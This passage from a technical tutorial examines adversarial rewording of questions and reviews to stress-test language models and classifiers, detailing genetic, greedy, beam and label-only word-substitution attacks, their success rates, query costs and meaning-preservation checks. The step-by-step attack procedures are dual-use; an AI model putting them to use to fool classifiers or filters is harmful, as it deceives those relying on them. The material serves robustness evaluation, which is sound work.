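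The ten variants that Song and colleagues print have neither fault. All ten end with "1982" and none has a doubled word, even though four of them delete "championships". Their program may keep an empty slot where it deletes a word, so that all variants have the same length. The replacement formula allows this, because it puts ∅ in place of a deleted word. But then there would be no reason to define p by the shorter parent. Anyone implementing the published formulas should assume that the faults are real and guard against them.

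Song and colleagues also describe crossover in two ways. Their appendix gives a formula, while their main text describes it more loosely as cutting each selected sentence into random segments and joining segments at random. Taken literally, the main text's version could produce "in 1982 Which linksman won", or a question made from pieces of three parents. The printed variants all keep the original word order, so they fit the formula better.

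### The stopping rule and the meaning of δ

The search ends when it reaches the generation limit, or earlier if

maxᵢ a(x₀, xᵢ) < δ

that is, if even the variant closest to the original question scores below δ. It is easy to mistake δ = 0.7 for a minimum score that each variant must reach. But if a population has scores of 0.72, 0.55 and 0.40, the search continues, and GAAP can still sample all three variants for the final set.

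The final set can include a batch made up entirely of variants below the threshold. Suppose τ is 2 and the search stops at generation 6 because every score has fallen below 0.7. GAAP then samples from generations 0, 2, 4 and 6, and every variant from generation 6 scores below 0.7.

The generation limit probably ends most searches. Crossover sometimes recreates the original question, which has a score of 1, and parents pass unchanged into the next population. A single copy of the original therefore keeps the maximum score above δ as long as selection keeps picking it.

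The threshold is also low, because a rescaled score of 0.7 is a cosine of only 0.4. A tester who wants a cosine of at least 0.8 needs a threshold of 0.9.

This conversion applies only to the two sentence-embedding models that Song and colleagues used, both from the SBERT family. They also used DeBERTa, a language model that in this version estimates whether one text follows from another. The estimate depends on the order of the texts, so they average the scores from both directions. If a variant follows almost certainly from the original question, but the original follows only weakly from the variant, the scores could be 1.0 and 0.4, which also average 0.7. The same threshold therefore means something different for each model, and a tester who switches models should choose it again.

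### Drift over the generations

Of the ten printed variants of the golf question, two have one edit, four have two and four have three. Only the two with one edit could have been in the first population, so the other eight needed at least one round of crossover or mutation.

The search is meant to change more words, but changing the same word repeatedly is riskier because its meaning can drift. As Song and colleagues write the formula, mutation draws from the substitution set of the word currently in the variant, which may itself be a substitute. "Golfer" can become "driver" in its golfing sense. The motoring sense of "driver" has "chauffeur" as a narrower term, so two mutations that each follow a WordNet link can produce "Which chauffeur won the Open title in 1982?"

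Replacing a word with a broader term and then a narrower one has a similar effect. "Golfer" can become "player" and then "chess player". Chess also has a US Open, so the new question may have a correct answer other than Watson. "Player" is also an old word for an actor, so the search could also produce "Which actor won the Open title in 1982?"

These chains of substitutions can start early. If a question has two key words and a variant has already replaced one of them, the next mutation changes that word again half the time. By generation t, a single word may have been replaced up to t + 1 times. "Golfer" takes three steps to reach "person", through "player" and "contestant", and a fourth step can lead to any of hundreds of kinds of person. Given enough steps, any ordinary noun in WordNet can turn into any other, because the hypernyms of all nouns lead up to "entity".

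Synonyms from word embeddings have the same problem. The attack by Alzantot and colleagues can also replace a word several times, and *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2019) calls the result "semantic drift". In a test of how far such chains of replacements lead, each word in a 50,000-word vocabulary was linked to at most eight close neighbours. Following the links put 19,122 words into one group, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". The links came from counter-fitted embeddings, so even counter-fitting doesn't stop a chain from joining opposites.

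The remedy in that work is to draw every substitute from the original sentence's sets and allow each word to change only once. Every substitute in the printed GAAP variants is one link from the word it replaced, which is consistent with such a rule but could also result from a search too short for chains to appear. The published formula contains no such rule, and selection is too weak to remove many variants that have drifted.

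### Filling the set of nine

After the search stops at generation T, GAAP collects the final set:

Per(x₀) = Uniform(Pop₀) ∪ Uniform(Pop_τ) ∪ Uniform(Pop_2τ) ∪ …

Here Uniform means a random sample in which every member of the population has the same chance of being picked. Similarity affects which variants become parents but has no effect in this sampling. GAAP samples every τ generations, starting at generation 0 and stopping at the last multiple of τ that doesn't exceed T. With T = 9 and τ = 3, for example, it samples from generations 0, 3, 6 and 9.

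Later samples should be less similar to the original question on average, but the generation number is only a rough guide to how much a variant has changed. A variant with one edit can survive unchanged from generation 0 to generation 9, and a mutant in generation 1 may already have had the same word changed twice.

In their experiments, Song and colleagues use exactly nine variants of every question in addition to the original. Inv-Entropy treats the versions of a question as a probability distribution, so its values are comparable between questions only if each has the same number of versions. If the search produces more than nine variants, they choose nine at random, and if it produces fewer, they duplicate some at random.

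Choosing variants at random can make their spread over generations less even. If the search supplies five variants from each of four generations, a random choice of nine out of the 20 has about a 3 per cent chance of including none from generation 0. Taking a fixed number from each generation avoids this.

Duplicates are a bigger problem. A question with only three distinct variants needs six copies to reach nine. The copies show how much the target model's answers vary by chance when the wording stays the same, which repeated queries already measure. Yet the question will appear to have been tested as thoroughly as one with nine distinct variants.

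### Repairing the procedure

*Perturbed examples reveal invariances shared by language models* (2023) divides methods of this kind into a transformation, constraints, a goal function and a search method. GAAP's transformation (WordNet substitution) and search method are clear. It puts few constraints on individual variants, and most of the repairs add some.

The most useful change is to store each variant during the search as a list with one slot per key word, instead of as a string of words. Each slot records which option from the original word's substitution set is in use. In the worked example, the original question is (golfer, title), and the variant without "title" is (golfer, ∅). Crossover swaps slots between variants, and mutation picks a new option for one slot from that slot's set. The program puts the chosen options into the sentence only when it needs the text.

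This keeps crossover aligned. All the lists have the same length, so the search can't lose "1982" or produce "Open Open". With two key words, the only possible cut is between the two slots, so every cut can have an effect. Storing variants this way also prevents drift through repeated substitution. For example, "chauffeur" can't replace "golfer" because it isn't in that word's substitution set.

The list doesn't prevent bad single substitutions such as "triple_crown", so each variant also needs a minimum similarity score. The simplest method is to discard variants below the minimum before they enter the population, which also stops them from becoming parents. A tester can set the minimum by reading a few dozen variants in order of score and noting where faulty questions start to appear. If the minimum is too high, the set will contain only close synonyms and lose the variety that GAAP is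 supposed to provide. Even a high minimum doesn't guarantee that a variant preserves the answer.

A cap on the number of edits limits drift that comes from changing several words at once. The rule in *SAFER* (2020) allows at most R words to change, each to a synonym from a table fixed in advance. For the earlier example of three key words with 13, 8 and 21 options, the possible numbers of variants are:

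| Edits | Variants |
|---|---|
| 1 | 42 |
| 2 | 545 |
| 3 | 2,184 |

A cap of two edits therefore leaves 587 of the 2,771 variants, still far more than the nine that the final set needs.

However, a plain cap on edits is crude. Among the printed golf variants, a cap of two would remove the one with "linksman", "win" and no "championships", which is a good question. It would keep the one with "driver" and "triple_crown", which is much worse but has only two edits. Counting only hypernyms, hyponyms and deletions towards the cap would avoid penalising synonyms, although "win", a hyponym of "get", would still count.

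Finally, the program should remove duplicates before it counts the variants. It should compare the finished sentences, ignoring capital letters and extra spaces, and drop any copy of the original question, which is already in the test. It should also replace WordNet's underscores with spaces at this point, so that "triple_crown" becomes "triple crown". Replacing them earlier would add a word to some variants and bring back the crossover fault in any program that still cuts strings.

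If fewer than nine distinct variants remain, the tester can run more generations or add substitutes for another key word. Neither may be enough for a very short question. The tester should then leave the question out or use fewer variants for every question, instead of adding copies to reach nine.

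## Steering the search by the model's answers, and its cost

GAAP finishes its search before the tester sends the target model anything. A tester who wants to find failures can instead query the model during the search and score each variant by how close it comes to producing a wrong answer. The steps of the genetic algorithm stay much the same, but every score requires at least one query.

### The 2018 attack, step by step

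Alzantot and colleagues attacked one classifier that labelled film reviews as positive or negative, and another that decided whether one sentence entailed a second, contradicted it or did neither. The attacker chooses a wrong label in advance, and a variant's fitness is the probability the classifier gives that label. If the classifier gives a reworded negative review a 22 per cent chance of being positive, the variant's fitness is 0.22.

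Mutation does most of the work. To change a text, the program:

1. picks a word at random, favouring words with many close synonyms and skipping articles and prepositions;
2. finds the word's eight nearest neighbours in counter-fitted embeddings and drops any that are too far away;
3. ranks these by how well they fit the surrounding words, according to a separate language model, and keeps the best four;
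4. tries each of the four in the text, queries the target model, and keeps the one that most raises the probability of the wrong label.

GAAP draws a substitute at random, whereas this mutation is a small search in itself and costs up to four queries.

The first population has 60 variants, each made by mutating the original text once. In every generation, the program stops if the best variant gets the wrong label. Otherwise it copies that variant unchanged into the next generation and fills the other 59 places with mutated children. It stops after 20 generations even if no variant has succeeded. Parents are drawn in proportion to fitness, so a variant with fitness 0.40 is eight times as likely to be picked as one with 0.05, a much stronger preference than in GAAP.

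At each position, crossover takes the child's word from one parent or the other with equal probability. If one parent is the short golf question with "linksman" and the other is the same question with "championship", the child has both edits a quarter of the time, neither a quarter of the time, and one of them half the time, regardless of where the edits are in the sentence. GAAP's single cut can combine the two edits only if it falls between them. Word-by-word crossover needs parents of equal length, which this attack always produces because it never deletes a word.

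In one example, a negative review contains the phrase "terrible acting, terrible plot, and terrible choice of actors". The attack changed the three uses of "terrible" to "horrific", "horrific" and "horrifying", "considered" to "regarded", and "kids" to "youngsters". The classifier labelled the original negative with 78 per cent confidence and the new version positive with 60 per cent confidence, although the new version was still clearly negative.

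Alzantot and colleagues ran the attack on 1,000 reviews that the classifier had labelled correctly, and allowed it to change at most 20 per cent of the words. It succeeded on 97 per cent of them and changed 14.7 per cent of the words on average. They compared this with a greedy version that applied the same mutation repeatedly to a single text, without a population or crossover. The greedy version succeeded on 52 per cent and changed 19 per cent of the words.

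The genetic attack succeeded on 70 per cent of 500 sentence pairs. It could change only the second sentence of each pair, and at most a quarter of its words. These sentences average nine words, so the attack could usually change only two. Alzantot and colleagues left the greedy version out of this test because it never succeeded within the limit.

The results are now mainly of historical interest, since both classifiers were small networks with accuracies of 90 and 83 per cent. The greedy version's 52 per cent is also a weak baseline, because that version changes a word chosen at random instead of searching for the one that would do the most damage, and it explores one text while the genetic attack explores 60. The gap between 97 and 52 per cent therefore reflects both evolution and many more attempts.

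### When the model returns only a label

Without probabilities, the attacker cannot tell a variant that nearly fooled the classifier from one that had no effect. Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi (2020), in *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting*, get round this by starting from a text that already fails and making it more like the original. In symbols, they

maximise S(x, x′) subject to F(x′) ≠ F(x)

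where x is the original text, x′ the variant, S their similarity score and F the label that the classifier returns. Similarity becomes the fitness and failure becomes a constraint.

The attack has three stages. It first swaps randomly chosen words for random synonyms until the label changes, or stops unsuccessfully once it has replaced 30 per cent of the words. It then restores original words, starting with those that most improve the similarity score, as long as the classifier still mislabels the text. The last stage is a genetic search with a population of 30. Mutation restores an original word if the text is still mislabelled without the substitute, and otherwise searches for a synonym that is closer to the original and keeps the text mislabelled. Crossover is word by word, and the program discards any child that the classifier labels correctly.

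Tests against BERT show how many words remain changed after each stage:

| Stages used | Film reviews | Business reviews | Sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random synonyms only | 20.1% | 24.3% | 34.6% |
| Original words put back | 6.0% | 9.7% | 21.0% |
| Words put back, then genetic search | 3.1% | 6.7% | 16.7% |

Putting words back produces most of the improvement and takes at most two queries for each replaced word. The genetic search then halves the remaining changes in film reviews, but helps less with sentence pairs. Maheshwary and colleagues compare the genetic search with stopping after the second stage, but not with a simpler search for the same job, so the table doesn't show that a genetic algorithm was needed.

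The genetic stage can also use many queries, because a mutation may try up to 50 synonyms. A tester can reduce the number by sorting the synonyms by similarity, which needs no queries, and trying them in that order until one fails.

One of their printed successes shows the risk of treating failure as a constraint, since a variant can satisfy it by changing the right answer. The first sentence says that larger ski resorts are 90 minutes away, and the second says that a 90-minute trip could reach larger ski resorts. The attack changed "ski" in the second sentence to "skating", and BERT changed its label from entailment to neutral. The new label is correct because the first sentence doesn't mention skating.

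The same approach works for questions if the tester treats the model's reply as the label. The tester starts from a golf variant that gets a wrong name and restores original words for as long as the reply stays wrong. The substitutes that remain are the ones needed to keep the reply wrong. If the model chooses its words partly at random, one wrong reply may be luck, so the constraint should be something like "wrong in at least three replies out of five", which takes five times as many queries.

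### Scoring free-text answers

Repeated answers can also provide the fitness score itself. Kumaran and colleagues grade several answers to each variant and take the average:

s(x′) = (1/T) · Σₜ Grade(ŷₜ, y)

Here ŷₜ is the t-th of T answers to the variant x′, and y is the correct answer to the original question. Each right answer is graded 1 and each wrong answer 0, and the search looks for variants with a low average grade, s. If the target model correctly names Watson in seven replies out of ten, s is 0.7. The model is closer to failing on that variant than on one with a score of 1, but a single reply to each would usually not show the difference.

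Kumaran and colleagues use ten answers, and they reject variants that fail checks on meaning before running any queries on them. They also reject variants that score exactly 0, reasoning that the task has probably collapsed. This removes some broken questions, but it would also remove valid ones that the model gets wrong every time because of a real weakness.

Choosing the lowest of many noisy scores exaggerates how much rewording lowers accuracy. Suppose the model answers correctly 80 per cent of the time whatever the wording. If each variant is scored on ten answers, about 3 per cent of variants will score 50 per cent or lower by chance. A search that scores 44 variants has a 77 per cent chance of finding at least one such score, and the tester might then wrongly report a wording that cuts accuracy from 80 to 50 per cent. The tester can avoid this by putting the winning variant and the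 original question to the model again and reporting only the new answers.

The grader can introduce errors too. Comparing strings is enough for multiple-choice letters, but it might mark "Thomas Watson" wrong if the expected answer is a shorter form of the name. A steered search would then favour wordings that elicit the longer name. A second language model can judge whether two answers mean the same, but this requires another call for each answer, and the search can also come to favour wordings that the second model misjudges. Where the provider reveals probabilities, the search can avoid most of these errors by scoring wordings on the probability of a particular wrong answer, as Liang and colleagues do.

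### Trading damage against similarity

Fitness can also combine several goals. In *Adversarial Black-Box Attacks On Text Classifiers Using Multi-Objective Genetic Optimization*, Mathai, Khare and colleagues (2020) give each variant three scores: the change in the classifier's probability, the overlap of words in the same positions, and the cosine similarity of the sentence embeddings. The overlap is the number of matching words divided by the number of distinct word-and-position pairs in the two texts. An eight-word question with one substitution has seven matches and nine pairs, so its overlap is 0.78.

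Mathai and colleagues prefer one variant to another outright only if it is at least as good on all three scores. Adding the scores together would mean deciding how to weigh similarity against damage. Under their rule, a mild rewording that does little damage can survive alongside a heavy rewording that does a lot. Their success rate averaged 66 per cent on short review sentences and 36 per cent on longer reviews.

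As written, their first score is the absolute change in probability, so a variant that raises the classifier's probability for the correct label also scores well. Measuring the fall in that probability instead would fix this flaw.

### Whether evolution earns its cost

Yoo and colleagues compared several search methods under the same substitutes and limits, so that only the search differed. In one test, they attacked BERT on 500 short film reviews using WordNet synonyms. Each substitute had to match the original word's part of speech, the whole text had to score at least 0.9 for similarity, and no word could change twice. The genetic search used the 2018 settings of 60 variants and up to 20 generations.

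| Search | Success | Average queries per success |
|---|---|---|
| Words in random order | 53.4% | 24 |
| Words ranked by deletion | 54.0% | 40 |
| Greedy | 59.4% | 69 |
| Beam, width 4 | 64.6% | 170 |
| Beam, width 8 | 65.8% | 303 |
| Genetic | 65.6% | 1,063 |
| Particle swarm | 65.4% | 2,078 |

Greedy search tries every substitute for every word, keeps the single most damaging change, and repeats. Beam search does the same but keeps the best few versions after each round, here four or eight. The two methods that need the fewest model queries go through the words once, in random order or in order of importance, and choose the most damaging substitute for each. Particle swarm optimisation is another population method, in which each variant takes words from its own best earlier version and from the best version in the group.

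Greedy search fooled BERT on 30 more of the 500 reviews than the random order did, and the narrower beam added another 26. Doubling the beam's width added only six more. The genetic search used three and a half times as many queries as the wider beam, but their results differed by only one review.

The query averages also understate how many queries the genetic search uses, because they cover only successful attacks. A failed search runs through all 20 generations.

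For a text of W words with T substitutes each, greedy search needs up to about W²T queries, since it may run for W rounds and try every substitute for every word in each round. A beam search of width b needs b times as many. Going through the words once needs about WT. The genetic search needs about gpT queries for g generations of p variants, however long the text is, so it needs relatively fewer queries as texts get longer.

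On the longer business reviews, with the same model and synonyms, the genetic search used fewer queries than the wider beam (8,257 against 9,674) but had a lower success rate (62.1 per cent against 67.3). Greedy search succeeded on 63.2 per cent with 1,480 queries. Particle swarm reached 74.9 per cent but needed nearly 29,000 queries. A population method can therefore succeed more often than the wider beam on long texts, though the 2018 genetic algorithm didn't. Over all 15 combinations of model, dataset and substitutes, the genetic algorithm had a higher success rate than the wider beam once and used more queries in 11.

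*Improving Stability Estimates in Adversarial Explainable AI through Alternate Search Methods* (Burger and Walter, 2025) reports more mixed results on a different task. It tests attacks on LIME, a program that explains a classifier's decision by listing the most influential words. The attacks search for small edits to a text that change the list but not the decision. On descriptions of medical symptoms, under one strict measure of change, the genetic search succeeded on 35 per cent of texts and greedy search on 4 per cent. On tweets, under another measure, greedy search succeeded on 65 per cent and the genetic search on 53 per cent. Each comparison used only about 20 texts, so a few texts can reverse the order. The genetic search took about 250 per cent more time, even with a population of ten and ten generations.

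Another option is to run a greedy search first and use evolution only to reduce the number of changed words. In *Generating Textual Adversaries with Minimal Perturbation*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2022) substitute words in order of importance until the classifier mislabels the text. They then restore the least important word and run a small genetic search over the remaining substitutes for a version that the classifier still mislabels. They repeat this until the search finds no such version. On long film reviews their method took 98 seconds per text, against 2,477 for the 2018 attack, and changed 2.3 per cent of the words. They acknowledge that restarting the genetic search after each restored word uses many queries.

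Even the smallest possible edit, replacing one word, can change a text's meaning. In the paper's own example, the attack changes "a good film" to "a harmless film" and leaves the other 16 words alone. "Harmless" is faint praise at best, so it is reasonable for a classifier to rate the new review less favourably.

### How looser limits can pass for better search

Evolutionary search appears to do better in more recent work. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (Singh, Brownlee and Elawady, 2026) presents a genetic attack called GAversary. It stores each variant as a list of replacements and their positions, which avoids copying the whole text. Crossover keeps each parent's replacements with a probability of one half. Mutation hides a word, uses up to four words on either side to find candidates that fit the gap, and picks the one that most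 favours a wrong label.

On short film reviews, GAversary cut BERT's accuracy from 84.2 to 19.5 per cent, with an average of 133 queries. It therefore fooled BERT on 77 per cent of the reviews BERT had classified correctly. This looks like a much better search than the 2018 algorithm, for which Yoo and colleagues found a success rate of 65.6 per cent with 1,063 queries.

But the limits on rewording were different. GAversary changed 21 per cent of the words, about four in a typical 20-word review, with no constraints on part of speech or similarity. In one example, "a powerful, naturally dramatic piece" of filmmaking became "a emphatic, naturally whopping piece". A search under the rules of Yoo and colleagues may have to reject many such variants, which would make it fail more often even if it explored just as well.

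Singh and colleagues also compare GAversary with two other attacks, BAE and A2T, which reduced BERT's accuracy to 36.5 and 59.8 per cent. The two attacks changed only 14 and 12 per cent of the words and used fewer queries than GAversary. A fairer test would allow all three attacks the same number of edits and queries. GAversary's query count is hard to check because the paper's text gives a population of 60 and its table of settings gives 20.

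The limits on permitted variants strongly affect the chance that at least one will fool the model. Suppose each variant has a 0.1 per cent chance of doing so, independently of the others. The chance that at least one works is about 10 per cent with 100 permitted variants and 63 per cent with 1,000. Looser limits therefore give the same search more to find, including variants that have changed the correct answer.

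In tests by Yoo and colleagues, the same genetic algorithm attacking the same BERT model on the same reviews succeeded 21.8 per cent of the time with counter-fitted embeddings, 65.6 per cent with WordNet and 80.0 per cent with HowNet. Changing the substitutes and their checks shifted the success rate by up to 58 percentage points, compared with only 12 points between the best and worst search methods using WordNet.

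They also give examples of published comparisons that mix up the two effects. TextFooler, a greedy attack from 2019, was presented as an improvement on the 2018 attack, but it filtered variants by sentence similarity, while the 2018 attack filtered words with a language model. The comparison for the label-only attack has a similar problem. Maheshwary and colleagues list 96.6 per cent success on sentence pairs, against 70 per cent for the 2018 attack, but their attack could choose from 50 synonyms for each word, while the 2018 attack started with eight.

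### The query bill

In the earlier example, the question's three key words have 13, 8 and 21 options, including deletion, which allow 2,771 variants. Asking the target model each variant five times, as Song and colleagues do, would take 13,855 queries.

A greedy search scores all 42 single edits and keeps one. It then tries up to 34 options for the two remaining words and up to 21 for the last word, for a total of at most 97 variants. A beam search of width eight scores the same 42 edits, then up to 8 × 34 and 8 × 21 variants, for a total of at most 482.

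The 2018 genetic search scores four candidates for each of its first 60 variants and for each of the 59 children in every generation. Over 20 generations, this comes to 240 + 20 × 236 = 4,960 scores, if the program stores each result instead of querying the model for it again. The table shows the maximum number of queries for each method, including five for the original question.

| Method | Variants scored | Queries |
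|---|---|---|
| GAAP | 9 | 50 |
| 50 random variants | 50 | 255 |
| Greedy | 97 | 490 |
| Beam, width 8 | 482 | 2,415 |
| Every variant with one or two edits | 587 | 2,940 |
| Every variant | 2,771 | 13,860 |
| Genetic, 2018 settings | 4,960 | 24,805 |

If the genetic search runs to the end, it takes more evaluations than testing every possible variant, because it scores many of them repeatedly. Testing every variant would also prove whether any permitted variant fails, apart from the noise in the answers. A genetic search makes sense only when there are far too many variants to list, which isn't true of a short question with a few protected key words.

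GAAP needs the fewest queries because it queries the model only on the finished set of ten questions, 50 times in total. Song and colleagues sampled 1,000 questions from each dataset, so scoring a model on one dataset takes about 50,000 queries. Greedy search could need 490,000 queries per model, and the genetic search nearly 25 million. However, GAAP's 50 queries per sampled question may well miss a rare wording that makes the model fail.

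Smaller settings require fewer queries. Kumaran and colleagues run four generations of 11 variants and ask for ten answers to each, for at most 440 queries per question, plus ten for the original. Their checks on meaning and realism add up to six calls per variant to a separate judge model. These calls aren't included in the query count, but a large judge may cost more per call than the model being tested.

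A tester can also spread the queries unevenly, asking each variant twice at first and using the other three queries only on variants that produced a wrong answer. This would save more than half the queries for a model that is usually right. But a variant that produces a wrong answer a third of the time can be missed, because the first two answers may both be correct. Song and colleagues suggest that a tester could also save queries with GAAP, which produces variants generation by generation, by stopping once further variants appear unnecessary. They leave the stopping rule to future work.

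### Choosing a search

Random edits suit a tester who wants to know how often rewording causes errors. If none of 50 randomly drawn variants fails, the tester can be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than 6 per cent of such variants would fail. A steered search can't support an estimate like this. Random edits are also the baseline for any steered search. If a genetic search finds no more failures in 500 queries than random edits do, the steering hasn't helped.

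Greedy search is the best first attempt at finding a failure. It takes relatively few queries to the model, is easy to program, and gives the same result each time if the model's answers don't vary. For long texts, even greedy search takes many queries, so Yoo and colleagues recommend ranking the words by importance and going through them once.

Greedy search never revisits a choice, so it can miss better combinations of edits. Suppose "linksman" lowers a model's accuracy on the golf question to 70 per cent and "player" lowers it only to 80 per cent. Greedy search keeps "linksman" and drops "player". But suppose a second edit would lower accuracy to 20 per cent when combined with "player" and only to 60 per cent with "linksman". Greedy search misses the better pair, while a beam search of width two finds it because it keeps both words after the first step.

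Beam search is therefore the sensible next step. Yoo and colleagues recommend it for texts of a sentence or two, and most questions are that short. In their test on short reviews, a beam width of four gave nearly all the benefit. If a question has only a few hundred permitted variants, a tester with enough queries can try them all instead.

A genetic search guided by the model's answers is hard to justify for short questions. It is more reasonable for long inputs with many replaceable words, especially if the tester runs the model locally and queries cost little. Zhao and colleagues also found it useful for reducing the number of edits after a search that uses fewer queries has found a failure. In each case, the tester should give beam search the same substitutes, limits and number of queries, and keep the genetic algorithm only if it finds more failures that pass a check for unchanged meaning.

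## Checking that a variant still asks the same question

A variant can be faulty in three ways. It may have a different correct answer from the original question, or more than one. It may mean something else. Or it may be a question that no person would ask. A tester should check for each fault separately, because a variant can pass one check and fail another.

| Variant | Same single answer | Same meaning | Natural |
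|---|---|---|---|
| Who was the golfer who won the US Open in 1982? | yes | yes | yes |
| Which linksman won the US Open in 1982? | yes | yes | no |
| Which professional golfer won the US Open in 1982? | yes | no | yes |
| Which player won the US Open in 1982? | no | no | yes |

"Professional golfer" adds a claim, but Watson was a professional, so he is still the only answer. "Player" also covers tennis, which has its own US Open. Jimmy Connors and Chris Evert won its singles titles in 1982, so a model that answers "Jimmy Connors" is correct.

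A change can also preserve the meaning but alter the correct answer. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of classifying a passage as Modern or Early Modern English. "Wherefore" means "why", but replacing one with the other can change the correct answer.

The tests a variant must pass depend on what the tester wants to claim. Counting a changed answer as an error requires only the first test. A claim that the model treats equivalent questions differently also requires the second, and a claim about ordinary users requires the third. A model that fails on "linksman" has a real weakness, but few users will encounter it.

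The expected answer must also be unique. In HARDEN, Kumaran and colleagues check that a variant keeps the evidence needed to derive the expected answer. The "player" question keeps everything that points to Watson, so it could pass this kind of check. The tester should also check whether any other answer has become correct.

### Similarity scores

Sentence embeddings respond strongly to shared words, and swapping one word leaves the rest of the text unchanged. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* reports an experiment that replaced up to ten words at a time in news items and measured the cosine similarity between the original and changed texts. Antonyms scored about as high as synonyms, and synonyms that fit the word's sense in context scored no higher than synonyms for its other senses. Even when the replacements were random common words, the average similarity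 stayed above roughly 0.8. Many attacks accept anything above about 0.85, and some set the limit lower.

Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, tested a program that uses cosine similarity to decide whether a rewritten instruction still means the same thing. It approved all 56 rewrites that changed the meaning. One changed "Withhold the study drug" to "Administer the study drug" and scored 0.96. A threshold high enough to block that rewrite would also have rejected some faithful ones, which scored as low as 0.87. The program did worst on changes of quantity and on changes from "must" to "should", which is another reason to protect numbers and dates before the search starts.

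Negation causes the same trouble. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) reports a cosine of 0.96 between two long sentences about grant funding that differ only in the words "very well", and a cosine of 0.98 when one of the sentences is negated.

Embeddings carry some information about meaning. When Frias compared reversals with paraphrases that shared just as many words with the original, the two best embedding models ranked the paraphrase higher 79 to 90 per cent of the time. But the best threshold depended on how many words the texts shared, and the collections were small. Nearly all WordNet variants share most of their words with the original question, so a good embedding model might help rank them. It would still need testing on faults like "driver", which are subtler than reversals.

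Some attacks compare the embeddings of the original word and its replacement instead of whole sentences. With counter-fitted embeddings, this comparison separates synonyms from opposites almost perfectly, but it does only slightly better than chance at separating synonyms that match the word's sense in the text from synonyms for its other senses. For "recommend" in "I highly recommend it", WordNet offers both "commend" and "urge", but only "commend" fits. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* counted such errors among 26,600 substitutions by PWWS, the WordNet attack from 2019. Only 20 per cent matched the sense in the text, while 75 per cent were synonyms for another sense of the word. An automatic tool identified the senses, so the exact shares are uncertain.

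### Entailment models

An entailment model, such as the version of DeBERTa that Song and colleagues used, can test whether two texts are equivalent. The tester runs it in both directions and keeps a pair only if each text implies the other. The tester first has to turn questions into statements, such as "A golfer won the US Open in 1982".

This test should reject "player", because a player winning the US Open doesn't imply that a golfer won it. It should also reject "professional golfer", although the answer is still Watson, so a tester who only needs variants that keep the same answer will lose some good ones. Song and colleagues average the scores for the two directions, which can hide a failure in one of them, so using the lower score is safer.

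In *Sentence Smith*, Li, Michail and colleagues (2025) used an entailment model for the opposite purpose, to find sentences whose meaning had changed. One of their edits replaces a word with its hypernym, which can turn "Penguins can't fly" into the false "Birds can't fly". They kept only pairs of original and edited sentences that the model labelled contradictory with more than 90 per cent confidence. Two annotators checked 200 of these pairs and found a changed meaning in 98 to 100 per cent. This is good evidence that the model's confident contradiction labels are correct, but a tester looking for valid variants relies on its entailment labels, which the annotators did not check.

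Performance can also drop to near chance on new material. An entailment model that Frias tried scored 0.83 on one set of rewritten instructions but only 0.53 on a set written separately, where chance is 0.5. A tester should try the model on a few dozen hand-labelled variants of the actual questions before trusting it.

### Perplexity limits and grammar checkers

Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model. For a text x of n tokens, which are words or pieces of words,

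PPL(x) = exp(−(1/n) · Σₜ log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁))

where P is the probability that the model gives each token after the ones before it. A perplexity of 60 means that the model was, on average, as unsure as if it had to choose among 60 equally likely tokens. Liang and colleagues set their limit at 60, using GPT-2, a small model from 2019.

A perplexity limit tests only fluency, so the algebra question with 3p in place of 2p passes although its answer is different. The limit can also reject a good variant because of one rare word, especially if the question is short. Suppose a question has a perplexity of 40, and a swap makes one token a thousand times less likely without affecting the others. If the question has 20 tokens, the perplexity rises to about 57 and the variant passes, but with 10 tokens it rises to about 80 and the variant fails.

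Some of the unaltered exam questions in the tests by Liang and colleagues already had a perplexity above 60. Limiting how far a variant's perplexity may rise above the original's would avoid penalising questions that were hard to read from the start.

Grammar checkers miss many errors that word substitution produces. In another experiment in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, a program put an average of 4.4 verbs per text into the wrong form, but LanguageTool, a free grammar checker, reported an average of one error per text.

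### Language models as judges

A language model can compare the two questions directly. Liang and colleagues give a judge model both versions and the correct answer to the original. The judge must confirm that each version entails the other, that the new one adds nothing and omits nothing essential, and that both have the same meaning and answer.

Two human annotators then reviewed a sample of rewordings. The judge had passed every rewording that either annotator accepted, but the first annotator rejected 23 per cent of the rewordings the judge had passed and the second rejected 32 per cent. The published ratios fit a sample of 52 rewordings, of which the judge passed 31, the first annotator accepted 24 and the second accepted 21.

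Liang and colleagues also report that none of their final rewordings changed what the question asked. But they checked this with the same judge that had filtered the candidates, so the measured failure rate was bound to be close to zero. The judge's mistakes do more harm in a steered search, because the search drifts towards variants with a changed answer.

A judge can agree with people on most variants and still miss most of the bad ones. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) tested judges on BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs in which one sentence should be grammatical and the other not. A human majority judged about 5.5 per cent of the pairs faulty. Language models that had to pick the better sentence agreed with the majority on 94 to 95 per cent of pairs but found only 9 to 20 per cent of the faulty ones, while a single person found 47 per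 cent. A judge that approved every pair would also have agreed with the majority about 94.5 per cent of the time, so a tester should report the share of bad variants that a judge catches.

A judge's verdicts also depend on how its instructions are worded. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found low consistency between the verdicts that models gave under different phrasings of the same task. Before relying on a judge, a tester can reword its instructions a few times and see how many verdicts change.

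A program should run all its checks on finished variants. Yoo and colleagues point out that the original genetic and particle swarm attacks didn't repeat their checks after crossover, so two valid parents could produce an invalid child that went undetected.

### What human readers found

In 2018, Alzantot and colleagues showed 100 of their successful adversarial film reviews to 20 volunteers, and 92.3 per cent of responses matched the original label, positive or negative. The volunteers also compared 100 reworded reviews with the originals on a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very different). The average was 2.23, which is close to the scale's midpoint of 2.5, though Alzantot and colleagues call the difference small. The two results are compatible because a review can lose much of its meaning and still be clearly negative.

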